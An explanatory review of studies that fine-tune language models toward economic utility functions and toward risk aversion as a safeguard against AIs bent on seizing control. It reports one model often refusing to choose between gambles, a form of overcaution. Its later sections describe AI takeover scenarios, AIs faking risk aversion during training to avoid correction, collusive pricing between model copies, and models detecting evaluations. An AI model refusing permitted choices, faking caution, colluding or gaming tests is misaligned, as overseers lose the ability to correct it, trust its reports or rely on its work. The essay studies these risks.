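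The strategy with the highest utility of the eight is to defect first, defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, so this is the moral label for the game. It averages 29.8 points against the expected opponents. If everyone used it, whoever moved first would take 90 and the other would accept 10, which averages 50 over the two roles. Its utility is 39.9, only 0.025 points more than that of "cooperate first, then defect whatever happens".

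This happens because T + S = 100 exceeds 2R = 90, so players who take turns being exploited get a higher average payoff than players who both cooperate. Many definitions of the prisoner's dilemma exclude such payoffs. In a variant of the experiment that left out the cues about the agent's identity, the *homo moralis* agent played this strategy. It had learned its formula correctly, but a developer who wanted a moral agent would probably be unhappy with the result.

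### How the trained agents played

The table compares the labels that the two utility functions imply with what the trained agents did. Each cell lists the opening move, the reply to cooperation and the reply to defection, in that order. C means cooperate, D means defect, and the numbers are cooperation rates in percent.

| T, R, P, S | *Economicus* label | *Economicus* agent | *Moralis* label | *Moralis* agent |
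|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 45, 15, 10 | D, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | D, D, C | 90, 32, 38 |
| 90, 55, 20, 10 | D, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | C, D, D | 100, 100, 0 |
| 80, 65, 25, 20 | C, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | C, C, D | 100, 100, 0 |
| 90, 65, 25, 10 | D, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | C, C, D | 100, 100, 0 |
| 80, 75, 30, 20 | D, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | C, C, D | 100, 100, 0 |
| 90, 75, 30, 10 | D, D, D | 100, 0, 0 | C, C, D | 100, 100, 0 |

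As player B, the *homo economicus* agent did what its formula requires, completely reversing GPT-4o's habit of returning cooperation. As player A, it opened with cooperation every time, although the formula recommends this in only one of the six games. Lu and colleagues noticed the problem and suspect that their training data caused it. They had selected 320 of the agent's 400 training games so that its best strategy would differ from that of other types of agent, such as an altruist or someone who hates falling behind.

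That selection probably removed nearly every game in which a selfish player A should defect. Player A can never fall behind by opening with defection, so an agent averse to falling behind defects in every game where a selfish one does. If the comparison included such an agent, all 320 selected games have the label "cooperate, defect, defect". An agent could then match at least 80% of its training labels by always giving that answer. GPT-4o's habit of opening with cooperation would have made this shortcut easier to learn. The choice of games could therefore teach the shortcut instead of the formula, even though every label was correct under the formula.

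The test instructions also limited answers to 20 characters, too few for the worked arithmetic in the agents' training answers. The agents might have matched the formulas more closely if the tests had let them write out their reasoning.

The ultimatum game results were more surprising. Both formulas imply that the second player should accept any offer on the list, because even the worst gives 15 points and rejection gives 10. The *homo economicus* agent accepted every 60–40 offer, 24% of 75–25 offers and no 85–15 offers. The *homo moralis* agent accepted only 2% of the 85–15 offers, while untrained GPT-4o had accepted 54% and people had accepted 81%. Training on the purely selfish utility function made the *homo economicus* agent more willing to give up points to reject an unfair split.

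This may be partly because the agent learned a pattern in the training answers. In the training games, the *homo economicus* answer for player B after A chose "RIGHT" was always 0, and in the ultimatum game a 0 in the corresponding place means "reject". But the agent accepted all the mildly unequal offers, so it wasn't just repeating the 0.

In the trust game, a selfish second player should keep everything. The *homo economicus* agent shared in 55% of games, but only 9% in the variant without identity cues. These figures may be unreliable, because the prompt printed for the trust game contradicts itself about which of the first player's moves gives the second player a choice.

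Lu and colleagues also fitted the full utility function to each agent's choices across all three games.

| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Untrained GPT-4o | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| *Homo economicus* agent | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| *Homo economicus* target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Homo moralis* agent | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| *Homo moralis* target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

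The *homo moralis* agent's Kantian weight moved most of the way to its target. The *homo economicus* agent's guilt fell, but its Kantian weight moved away from zero. Lu and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as the model's true preferences and call them pseudo-true values, the best fit that this function allows. Their warning is justified because, with envy slightly below zero, the function fitted to the *homo economicus* agent assigns a higher utility to accepting an 85–15 offer than to rejecting it, yet the agent never accepted one.

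### Driverless cars

To test whether the training carried over to other subjects, Lu and colleagues gave the agents questions from a 2016 survey by Bonnefon and colleagues about a driverless car that must either kill its passengers or hit a larger group of pedestrians. When asked for the moral choice with ten pedestrians in the road, both trained agents chose to sacrifice the passenger every time. GPT-4o without the fine-tuning did the same, so this result gives no evidence about the fine-tuning's effect.

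Lu and colleagues asked the agents to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to buy a car that saves the most lives. The *homo economicus* agent's average answer was 20 with a family member on board and 87.5 with a coworker. The *homo moralis* agent answered about 66 and 67 in the same two cases. The researchers interpret the *homo economicus* answers as self-interest responding to personal stakes, and the *homo moralis* answers as a Kantian rule that treats everyone equally.

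The utility functions don't support that interpretation well. In both versions the agent is itself a passenger and dies if the car swerves, so an agent that counts only its own payoff should want the car that protects its passengers, whoever is sitting next to it. The *homo economicus* agent rated that car 0 with a family member and 1.35 with a coworker. Its formula also has no term for partiality toward family. The standard deviation of 40 is about as large as it can be for the average of 20, which means the agent answered 0 in roughly 80% of sessions and 100 in the rest. It therefore wanted neither car in most sessions with a family member.

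The *homo moralis* agent's answers match impartiality, but they are also close to those of untrained GPT-4o, which were 66 and 71. Chen and colleagues report that this agent tracked human moral judgments more closely than the other two models, but Lu and colleagues' figures only partly support this. With a family member on board, people's average rating of how appropriate it is to save the most lives was 60, compared with 94 for the *homo moralis* agent and 96 for untrained GPT-4o. With a stranger on board, untrained GPT-4o was closer to people's average of 74, at 88 compared with nearly 100 for the *homo moralis* agent.

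### Prices

In the pricing test, two copies of an agent sold competing products for 300 rounds, and each saw past prices and its own profits. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm maximises its own profit in a single round, the equilibrium price is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. One prompt told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged them to explore and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more units. The table gives average prices in the last 20 rounds of three runs, next to the one-round equilibrium price that each utility function implies.

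| Agents | "Don't undermine profit" | "Lower prices sell more" | Implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 | none |
| *Homo economicus* | 1.73 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| *Homo moralis* | 1.64 | 1.44 | 1.71 |

The last column follows from the demand function that Lu and colleagues used. When both firms charge p and each sells to a share s of potential customers, the equilibrium condition for a Kantian weight κ is

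4(p − 1)(1 − s − κs) = 1.

This gives a price of 1.47 with κ = 0, 1.71 with κ = 0.5, and the monopoly price of 1.93 with κ = 1. The price rises with κ because κ puts weight on what a firm would earn if both firms charged the same price, which is what a cartel would consider. The formula includes the firm's earnings but has no term for the effect on customers.

The *homo moralis* agents should therefore have charged more than the *homo economicus* agents, at least in a single round, but they charged less under both prompts. Lu and colleagues call these low prices consistent with Kantian preferences. They would be if the agents also considered customers' welfare, but the function that produced their labels leaves it out. The low prices seem to be a welcome accident, perhaps because GPT-4o associates moral language with fair dealing. The *homo economicus* agents matched their formula closely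 under the second prompt. Their higher prices under the first are also compatible with self-interest, since repeated play can make high prices worth sustaining.

When one agent of each type was paired under the first prompt, prices were about 1.67, slightly higher than with two *homo moralis* agents. The *homo moralis* agent tended to stick to one price, which let its rival keep prices high and earn more. With so few runs, the smaller differences may not be reliable.

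### General safety tests

The most striking effects of fine-tuning were on tests unrelated to games. On StrongREJECT, which measures resistance to prompts designed to extract harmful answers, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.22 before fine-tuning to 0.84 after. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the fine-tuned model answered 97% of questions correctly both when the text contained the answer and when the right answer was "unknown". It complied with 96% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 92%, and its factual accuracy hardly changed.

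Neither utility function has a term for harmful requests or stereotypes, so these gains are side effects. Lu and colleagues do not state which of the two agents they tested, but Chen and colleagues attribute the scores to the Kantian one. If the *homo economicus* agent improved as much, the Kantian term can't be the reason for the gains.

The format of the training examples may also explain the result. Each example starts with a system message about careful decision-making, followed by orderly reasoning, and GPT-4o might have become more resistant after 400 such examples on any subject. It might also have become worse at following the convoluted instructions that many of these prompts rely on, and an answer that misses the point counts as harmless. Lu and colleagues did not fine-tune a comparison model on the same training prompts with different labels, which would have helped distinguish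 between these explanations.

### Moral rewards in a repeated game

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a much smaller model, Google's Gemma2-2b, with reinforcement learning instead of target answers. The model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, mainly against an opponent that copied its previous move. The utilitarian reward was the players' total points, and the deontological reward was here a penalty of 3 points for betraying a cooperator. They also tried a game reward, the agent's own points in that round, and a combination of the game reward with the penalty. The agent lost 6 points for any answer other than the two permitted words.

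During training, all four rewards produced behaviour that fit them. The game reward led to near-constant defection, which earns 1 point a round against an opponent that copies the agent's moves, while steady cooperation would earn 3. This reward counted only the current round, so the repeated-play error was built into the training signal. The deontological agent almost never broke its rule. It also came to cooperate in general, although after a defection its reward was the same whatever it did.

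To test unlearning, Tennant and colleagues trained a model on the game reward for 500 rounds of updates, then on a moral reward for another 500. Cooperation rose, but not to the level of models trained only on the moral reward. In later tests, the retrained models and the moral-only models played similarly. If someone notices that a wrong reward has made a small model selfish, further training can therefore at least partly reverse the effect.

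The transfer tests used four other games with two moves each. One is a coordination game in which each player gets 1 point if both choose the move corresponding to "cooperate", 4 points if both choose "defect", and nothing if they choose differently. A utilitarian should choose "defect", which gives an average total of 4 points a round against an opponent that moves at random, compared with 1 for "cooperate". But the utilitarian agent kept choosing "cooperate". In the prisoner's dilemma, "maximise the total" and "always cooperate" had earned the same rewards against a cooperative partner, and the agent had learned to always cooperate, which is the simpler rule.

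The agent may have learned something even simpler, such as choosing a move by its position in the table of payoffs. The new games used new words for the two moves, but the cooperative move always came first in the table. When Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of both the rows and the columns, the selfish agents chose "cooperate" as often as they had previously chosen "defect". When the researchers swapped the meanings of the original words, the selfish agents appeared very moral because they kept choosing the same word. Position can't explain all of the agents' behavior, since the deontological agents also responded to the opponent's last move. Still, good scores across several games with the same layout are weak evidence that an agent has learned a moral principle.

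The training also affected responses to prompts that mentioned no payoffs. When told only that they were playing a game and that the other player had just chosen the first option, the selfish agents picked the second more often than chance. Tennant and colleagues suggest that selfishness learned in one setting may spread to others, but they acknowledge that word order could also explain much of this result. When asked whether to clean a shared flat or wait for a flatmate to do it, the agents chose almost at random, leaning slightly in the direction of their training.

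### Training on economics problems

In *Reasoning Like an Economist*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Recon, a model with seven billion parameters, on exam-style questions instead of a single utility function. The 1,800 training questions covered topics such as equilibria, repeated games and biases in decision-making. They first fine-tuned an existing reasoning model on 868 of a stronger model's solutions, all of which ended in the right answer, and then used reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on 300 new questions rose from 48% to 60% after the first stage and to 63% after the second.

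Zhou and colleagues also tested Recon on games it had not trained on. Two copies of the model played ten games, 20 times each, and reached a Nash equilibrium in 69% of plays overall, up from 59% before training. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rate rose from 95% to 100%. In a game where two firms compete in a market, it fell from 15% to 10%, a difference of one play in 20. In a second set of ten games, the model's win rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 49% to 56%, but each game was played only ten times, so the gap could easily be chance.

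Zhou and colleagues conclude that training on economics problems gives a model an "equilibrium prior", a general tendency to look for mutual best responses. The improvement in several unfamiliar games supports this, but the market game, which is the closest to commercial use, is an exception. They also count equilibrium as success, even in the prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of the same model both defect and both do worse than if they had cooperated. A company running both copies would consider that a failure. The original model already defected in nearly every case, so the economics training can have added very little to its tendency to defect.

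### The case for governing agents through games

Chen and colleagues want regulators to use such games for both evaluation and training. An evaluator would first have a model play the games, fit a utility function to its choices and compare the result with human data. A developer could then generate training examples from a chosen utility function, and the evaluator would test the retrained model in other settings before certifying it. Chen and colleagues propose this mainly because common safety tests assess one answer to one user, and a model that is harmless in conversation could still be dangerous when it sets prices in competition with copies of itself.

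Under the proposal, evaluators could use a trust game to test whether an agent honours obligations to a client, and repeated price-setting to test for collusion. They would need access to the model but not to its weights. A certificate would cover one version of a model with particular instructions, tools and powers, and it would lapse if any of these changed. If a certified model later caused harm, its developer would be presumed not to have been negligent, though a court could find otherwise. A stricter scheme would require insurance for high-impact systems. Evaluators would vary the payoffs and descriptions to stop developers from training models to recognise the tests. The law would treat deliberate test detection like the devices that some carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests.

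The experiments above add to the strong case for testing agents in games. Playing the game immediately showed that an agent trained on the *homo economicus* formula would refuse 15 points out of 100, which nobody would have guessed from reading the formula.

The case for summarising an agent by a few fitted parameters is weaker. Chen and colleagues insist that a profile is useful only if it predicts behaviour beyond the games used to estimate it, but the *homo economicus* agent's profile gets the 85–15 offers wrong even though they were among the choices used to fit it. The results also differ between accounts of the same project. Chen and colleagues put GPT-4o's envy at 0.18, close to the human value, while the February 2026 version of Lu and colleagues' paper puts it at 0.04. Chen and colleagues also describe *homo economicus* agents as settling at the monopoly price, whereas in that version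 of the Lu paper the agents stopped a little over halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. A regulator would learn more from published choices for every game and wording than from three parameters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Chen and colleagues cite two findings as signs that narrow training can change behaviour widely. In a 2026 study by Jagadeesh and colleagues, reinforcement learning on desirable traits in one domain improved many unrelated alignment scores. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

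This makes the improved safety scores less reassuring. If training on 400 game solutions can raise resistance to harmful prompts from 0.22 to 0.84, it can presumably also change behavior that nobody measured, in directions that are hard to predict from the formula. Lu and colleagues' agents already show some such changes, including the rejected offers and the low prices.

Economic labels may also cause less trouble. When Betley and colleagues had the user ask for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code did not produce the broad effect. The intentions that the examples implied the assistant had seem to have mattered more than the code. In Lu and colleagues' training data, the system message instructs *homo economicus* to maximise its own expected payoff, so defecting follows the instructions and suggests little malice. A file of "defect" labels without such a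 message might be riskier, because the model would have to infer what sort of agent gives those answers.

That is only an analogy, and the results so far don't show whether it holds. Lu and colleagues found no harm in their safety tests, but they tested only one trained agent and didn't ask open-ended questions like those of Betley and colleagues. Tennant and colleagues saw selfish behaviour outside the training game, but their model was very small and the order of two words may partly explain the result. A direct test would be to fine-tune three copies of one model on the same game prompts, one with *homo economicus* labels, one with *homo moralis* labels and one with randomly shuffled labels, and then ask all three the open-ended questions. The copy with shuffled labels would show how much of any change came from the format alone.

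## Experiments that teach risk aversion from a formula

To label a prisoner's dilemma, Lu and colleagues had to assume how often other people cooperate. Labeling a choice between gambles with stated probabilities requires no such assumption. Once a developer has picked a utility function, they can calculate the right answer. Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, who wrote Forethought's proposal for risk-averse AIs, see this as one of the main advantages of risk aversion as a training target.

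They want risk aversion as a safeguard in case an AI ends up with goals that its developers didn't intend. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing control of the world. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, only an offer of more than half of everything would persuade it to cooperate. Now suppose it has the CARA utility function with a constant of 0.01 per dollar, u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w), which never exceeds 1 however large w is. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will honour an offer of x dollars, it prefers to cooperate when

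0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.50,

which is true from about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

### Calculating the right choice

The training labels come from the same function. A 50% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1 − e^(−1)) = 0.316. A sure $38 has the same utility, so the label is "gamble" if the alternative is a sure $37 and "take the money" if it is a sure $39.

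Thornley and MacAskill also propose adding risk aversion to ordinary reinforcement learning by paying the AI real money that depends on its reward. The payments are set so that the utility of the money rises linearly with the reward. For a reward r of at least 0 and less than 1, a payment of −100 × ln(1 − r) dollars would do this. The AI would receive $69 for a reward of 0.5 and $230 for a reward of 0.9. An AI that maximises its expected reward then also maximises its expected CARA utility, and the method needs no labels.

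The labels are accurate only if the probabilities are, which is easy to ensure when the developer invents the gamble. But Thornley and MacAskill want some training gambles in which the AI has to estimate the probabilities itself. To label those correctly, the developer needs to know the true probabilities.

### Labels that don't depend on wealth

Under CARA, the agent's wealth doesn't affect which gamble is best, so the labeller can omit it. This is useful because the labeller may not know the agent's wealth, which can change the best choice under other utility functions. If the agent already has w dollars, winning x more gives a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w) × e^(−0.01x). The factor e^(−0.01w) is the same for every option, so it can't change their order. This is also true if the agent's other wealth is uncertain, provided it is independent of the gamble.

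Most other utility functions lack this property. Logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln(w), is a standard choice in economics and makes an agent more willing to take risks as it gets richer. The table shows how much a 50% chance of $100 is worth under each function, and whether the gamble or a sure $40 is the right choice.

| Agent's wealth | Worth under CARA | CARA label | Worth under logarithmic utility | Logarithmic label |
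|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $38 | Take $40 | $23 | Take $40 |
| $80 | $38 | Take $40 | $40 | Either |
| $10,000 | $38 | Take $40 | $49.88 | Gamble |

With $10, for instance, the sure $40 gives ln(50) = 3.91, while the gamble gives the average of ln(110) and ln(10), which is 3.50. A labeller who assumes that the agent has $10 when it has $10,000 will therefore mark the wrong answer as correct. The same error will occur whenever the sure amount is between $23 and $49.88, and the label will always be too cautious.

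It may be unclear what counts as an AI's wealth. It could include payments that the AI expects later, or money that goes to other copies of the same model. Thornley and MacAskill point out that CARA labels are the same however wealth is defined, and that only CARA and risk-neutral agents have preferences that don't depend on their wealth.

Under CARA, the agent's other wealth doesn't affect the right choice, but only if that wealth is independent of the gamble. Suppose the gamble pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and the agent already holds a ticket that pays $100 on tails. Taking the gamble now guarantees $100. Taking the sure $40 leaves the agent with $40 and a half-chance of $100, together worth $78. The agent should therefore gamble, but a labeller who doesn't know about the ticket would still write "take $40".

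CARA labels also don't depend on how many times the agent will face a choice. This makes the labels simple, but some are strange. A CARA agent that values a 50% chance of $100 at $38 values a hundred independent gambles of this kind at $3,800, so it would prefer a sure $4,000, even though the hundred gambles have a 97% chance of paying more. Thornley and MacAskill count this consistency between single and repeated choices as a strength, because it gives an AI that reflects on the long run no reason to abandon its risk aversion. They also say that CARA is a bad model of human preferences.

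Training toward constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) removes the omitted variable, wealth, because CARA preferences don't depend on it. This is reasonable for an AI's attitude to risking its own money, since the designers can pick whatever attitude makes the AI safe. It doesn't work for an agent acting on behalf of a person whose attitude to risk changes with wealth. CARA labels for that agent would be wrong, even though they would be just as easy to compute.

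### Choosing the constant

Safety alone allows a wide range of constants. A constant of 0.1 would make the agent dangerously cautious. Offered a 51% chance of $394 for cooperating or a 99% chance of stealing $10, it would steal, because the expected utility is 0.51 for cooperating and 0.63 for stealing. With a constant of 0.01, it would cooperate. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that an AI with a constant of 0.000001 would still cooperate for about $3.94 million, which could be a reasonable price for very capable labour. Such an AI would treat everyday gambles almost as a risk-neutral agent does.

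But training on small gambles can't teach the milder function. With a constant of 0.000001, a 50% chance of $100 is worth only about an eighth of a cent less than $50, so almost every label would be the same as for a risk-neutral agent. Developers who can afford to offer only small amounts in training are therefore pushed toward a formula that is far more cautious than safety requires.

### From $100 prizes to astronomical ones

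Developers can't train an AI by offering it real control of the world, so the plan depends on whether what the AI learns from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test this. Their training gambles had prizes of up to $100, and the prizes in their hardest test were so large that the amounts spanned 98 orders of magnitude. Because no economy contains that much money, they told the model that such sums stand for correspondingly large quantities of resources. The model had to choose between a likely, modest prize, which represented cooperating for pay, and a less likely but vastly larger one, which represented rebelling.

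The researchers used several methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. For supervised fine-tuning, they wrote 1,000 worked answers. A variant called tie training replaced 300 of the questions with ones in which two or three options had exactly equal utility. For DPO, they used 600 pairs of answers. Activation steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations while it answers.

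| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% |
| Tie training | 70% |
| DPO | 52% |
| Activation steering | 39% |

The effects also appeared in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. In a workshop abstract for the same project, Zhang and colleagues give slightly different rates (65% for fine-tuning, 67% for tie training and 46% for DPO), so small gaps between methods mean little. They also report that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

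This is a large change to get from a few hundred or a thousand computed labels. But as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it is far from a reliable safeguard, because the best models still took the risky option about 30% of the time. Choosing at random would score 50% on questions with two options, so the DPO result shows that training removed most of the model's preference for high expected value, but not that the model learned the formula.

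The jump of 98 orders of magnitude is less demanding than it sounds, because once all the prizes are above several hundred dollars, their utilities are all close to 1 and an option's expected utility is close to its probability of paying. The right answer is then the option most likely to pay, whether the prizes are thousands of dollars or 10^90. A model that had learned only to take the likelier prize, and nothing about the exponential function, would pass this test.

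The DPO data may have encouraged the shortcut of favouring caution. In every pair, the better answer was the CARA choice and the worse one was the choice with the highest expected value. When those two choices differ, the CARA choice is always more cautious, so a model could satisfy all 600 pairs by favouring caution, and no pair would penalise it for being too cautious. Adding pairs in which the worse answer is too cautious would be easy, since the same solver can produce them.

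Judging answers was easier for a model than giving them. Zhang and colleagues' reward model ranked risk-averse reasoning above both risk-neutral and excessively cautious reasoning in 99.6% of pairs. A developer could use the reward model to score an agent's attempts during reinforcement learning.

### A written character instead of worked answers

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues taught the same formula without giving the model any solved gambles in the benchmark's format. They wrote first-person descriptions of a character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and stated the CARA function with its constant of 0.01. A frozen copy of the model received the description and acted as the teacher. The student, which did not receive the description, responded to 960 open-ended situations, from personal finance to charity grants. Training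 then moved the student's word probabilities toward the teacher's.

This weakens the accuracy argument, because no solver checks the teacher's answers. If the teacher misapplies the formula, the student learns the mistake. But the training also covers situations that nobody has reduced to a list of prizes and probabilities.

Dhoot and colleagues compared the students with models trained using Zhang and colleagues' methods, testing both on formats that neither set of models had seen in training. Depending on the format, the models had to act through a software tool, make a decision hidden inside a larger task, work with words such as "likely" instead of numerical probabilities, or divide a budget instead of choosing from a menu. For each of two Qwen models, the best student made the CARA choice in at least 90% of cases on average, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on solved gambles.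 For two Gemma models, training on solved gambles worked at least as well as the character description.

The typical benefit may be smaller than the Qwen result suggests, because Dhoot and colleagues tried twelve descriptions and these figures are for the best student. In the standard format, the average Qwen student improved much less than the average Gemma student, although all four models followed the description well when it was in their prompt.

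When asked to divide a budget, models trained on solved gambles often put all the money into the gamble. They followed the format of their training answers but didn't show the caution those answers were supposed to teach. Under the formula, a CARA agent with a constant of 0.01 would invest only about $16 if each dollar invested returned either $2.50 or nothing, with equal chances. That amount would be the same whether its budget was $1,000 or $1 million.

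The character-trained models made a different mistake. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles close to the point of indifference, where a model has to know how risk-averse to be. The larger Gemma student answered these without calculating and was too cautious on every one. Each error is small, since taking a sure $37 over a gamble worth $38 loses the equivalent of $1. But the errors show that this student had learned a general preference for safety instead of the constant in its description.

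In the description, statements about what the character is like worked better on all four models than rules about what to do in particular situations. Adding worked examples of gambles usually lowered the rate of CARA choices, possibly because half of the examples ended in taking the gamble, while most of the tests rewarded caution.

Training also made all four models more myopic, meaning more likely to prefer an immediate reward to a better one later. The formula has no term for time, so this is a side effect. It may have occurred because cautious people in the pretraining text also prefer money now. Apart from the intended change in risk aversion, this was the largest consistent change. Power-seeking changed only modestly, and general knowledge scores stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original models' scores.

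Myopia could interfere with the deals that risk aversion is meant to make possible. For work that humans can't evaluate yet, such as research on AI safety, Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying later. With a five-year delay and a discount rate of 10% a year, the payment needed rises from $394 to about $633. If training raised the discount rate to 50%, it would be about $3,000. That is still cheap, but no delayed payment, however large, would persuade an AI that ignored distant payments altogether. Thornley is also an author of both training studies, so it would be useful for other groups to repeat them.

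### Training toward other utility functions

Models can also learn formulas other than CARA. Wang and colleagues computed labels from six target functions and trained six small models on each. Three of the targets, including logarithmic utility, have constant relative risk aversion, under which choices depend on the share of wealth at stake. Two are CARA functions, and the last comes from prospect theory, which describes people as weighing losses more heavily than gains.

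Their labels contain deliberate random error. They drew each label at random, with a higher chance of marking the option with the higher expected utility and a chance near one half when the options were nearly equal. Even the true function can't predict such labels perfectly, and its accuracy ranged from 94% to almost 100%.

After DPO, the models matched between 85% and 98% of new labels. They matched 94% to 98% for the risk-seeking function, at least as high as for the cautious ones, though its labels were also the least noisy. A model's success in learning a formula is therefore not evidence that the formula is right. Putting up to 40 solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models did not help.

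In Wang and colleagues' experiment, DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning did better. The two comparisons differ in several ways. One likely reason for the different results is that Wang and colleagues mostly tested gambles like the ones in training, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested much larger ones. Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning answers also included worked reasoning, which a model can reuse when the amounts change, while Wang and colleagues trained only on the choice.

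On a questionnaire about risk in five areas of life, the training changed the models' answers about finance most, with smaller differences for health, ethics, recreation and social life. This is reassuring for a developer who wants a financial adviser with a client's attitude to risk, but less so for anyone who hopes that training on money will make an agent cautious about seizing power.

### How recent models handle risk without this training

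Whether a formula makes a model more or less cautious depends on how cautious the model is to begin with. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured this starting point for models from several companies by varying a sure amount until the model switched to it from a gamble. When the gamble was a 50% chance of 20 game tokens, GPT-4.1 valued it at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. A risk-neutral agent would score 9.5 rather than 10 because the sure amounts went up in whole tokens.

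Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models calculate each option's expected value and choose the highest. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious and more sensitive to context, and its answers varied more between repeated runs and between wordings than those of three other leading models. The newer Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and very often refused to choose.

Another experiment used gambles with equal chances of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times their expected value. The table shows how much of the expected value each model would give up for a certain payoff. The last two rows follow from the formulas.

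| | Expected value of $10 | Expected value of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Within 4% of zero | Within 4% of zero |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| CARA with a constant of 0.01 | 1% | 50% |
| Logarithmic utility, no other wealth | 13% | 13% |

The leading models already become more cautious as the stakes rise, which is the direction Thornley and MacAskill want. But the formula requires much more caution at high stakes. A CARA agent would choose a sure $5,000,070 over a gamble with equal chances of $5 million and $15 million. The result for Qwen3-8B fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that the same model almost never took the safe option before training. That low starting point may therefore not be typical of more capable models.

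Training unrelated to gambles can also make a model cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 language models and found that tuning them for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. A 10% higher ethics score was associated with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. They warn that this can discourage valuable risk-taking. A developer who adds CARA labels to an already cautious model could make it more cautious than intended, and may not notice if they measure only small gambles.

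### Other people's money and lives

Thornley and MacAskill want the AI to be risk-averse only about its own resources. But in both training studies, some of the caution carried over to choices about lives saved and money for a user. Zhang and colleagues describe this as partial generalisation across different goods. Dhoot and colleagues found strong generalisation to computing time but weaker generalisation to lives and users' money.

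This is good evidence that the model has learned more than a pattern about dollars, but the behaviour is often a mistake. An agent that applied the formula to lives, with a constant of 0.01 per life, would save 100 people for certain rather than take an even chance of saving 1,000, although the gamble saves 500 on average. Some people would defend that choice. But the same agent would also prefer a 51% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 50% chance of saving a million, which almost nobody would defend.

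The same thing happens with a client's money. Suppose a client with $500,000 in savings can choose between a sure $400 and a 95% chance of $10,000. The formula gives the sure $400 a utility of 0.982 and the gamble 0.950, so the agent would recommend the $400. If the client's own utility is logarithmic, the gamble is worth about $9,495 to them. Dhoot and colleagues print a test item with a similar answer key, in which an AI has $70,000 in its own account. The key favors a gamble with a 14% chance of losing everything and an 86% chance of winning $28,000 over one with a 22% chance of losing everything and a 78% chance of winning $890,000.

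Being more careful with other people's money can be reasonable. Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose for a human by estimating what that person would want, and five of nine models gave different valuations depending on who would benefit. Opus 5 valued the half-chance of 20 tokens at 9.10 for itself and 7.98 for a human, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued it at 9.60 and 7.76. The lower values for a human may be a fair guess, since most people dislike risk. An agent trained on CARA labels, by contrast, may be applying a rule that its designers wrote for another purpose instead of estimating the person's preferences.

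Training labels for gambles with the AI's own money can't determine which of these an agent will do, so the developer has to include gambles with a client's money and label them with the client's utility function. Wealth matters again for some of those labels, and the developer has to state it in the prompt.

### Timidity, faked caution and usefulness

Thornley and MacAskill discuss several ways the plan could fail even if all the labels are correct. For example, a model trained to avoid risky gambles might take on the whole personality of someone who avoids them. Such a person could be unambitious, timid or full of regret after losing a bet. This would be related to emergent misalignment. They suggest testing for it and, if necessary, adding training text about AIs that are risk-averse but otherwise admirable.

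Some critics worry that a timid AI with bad goals would be too cautious to accept a deal, because accepting would reveal that its goals are bad. The usual answer is that a clear offer with few conditions is the safe option. This holds if the AI reasons by the formula, but less so if it has learned to avoid anything unfamiliar. Dhoot and colleagues' results partly support the worry, since one student was too cautious near indifference despite an instruction in its description not to be timid. But a general disposition toward caution might also make an AI less likely to rebel.

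A more serious problem is that an AI could fake risk aversion. If it already has ambitious goals and understands that it is in training, it can choose the cautious gamble every time so that developers deploy it unchanged. Correct labels don't prevent this, because a faking AI and a genuinely risk-averse one give the same answers.

Thornley and MacAskill reply that risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, so an AI may acquire it before it understands enough to fake it. They cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. They also argue that risk aversion is a broader target than full alignment, since even an AI that wants paperclips would be safe enough if each additional dollar's worth of paperclips mattered less to it than the last.

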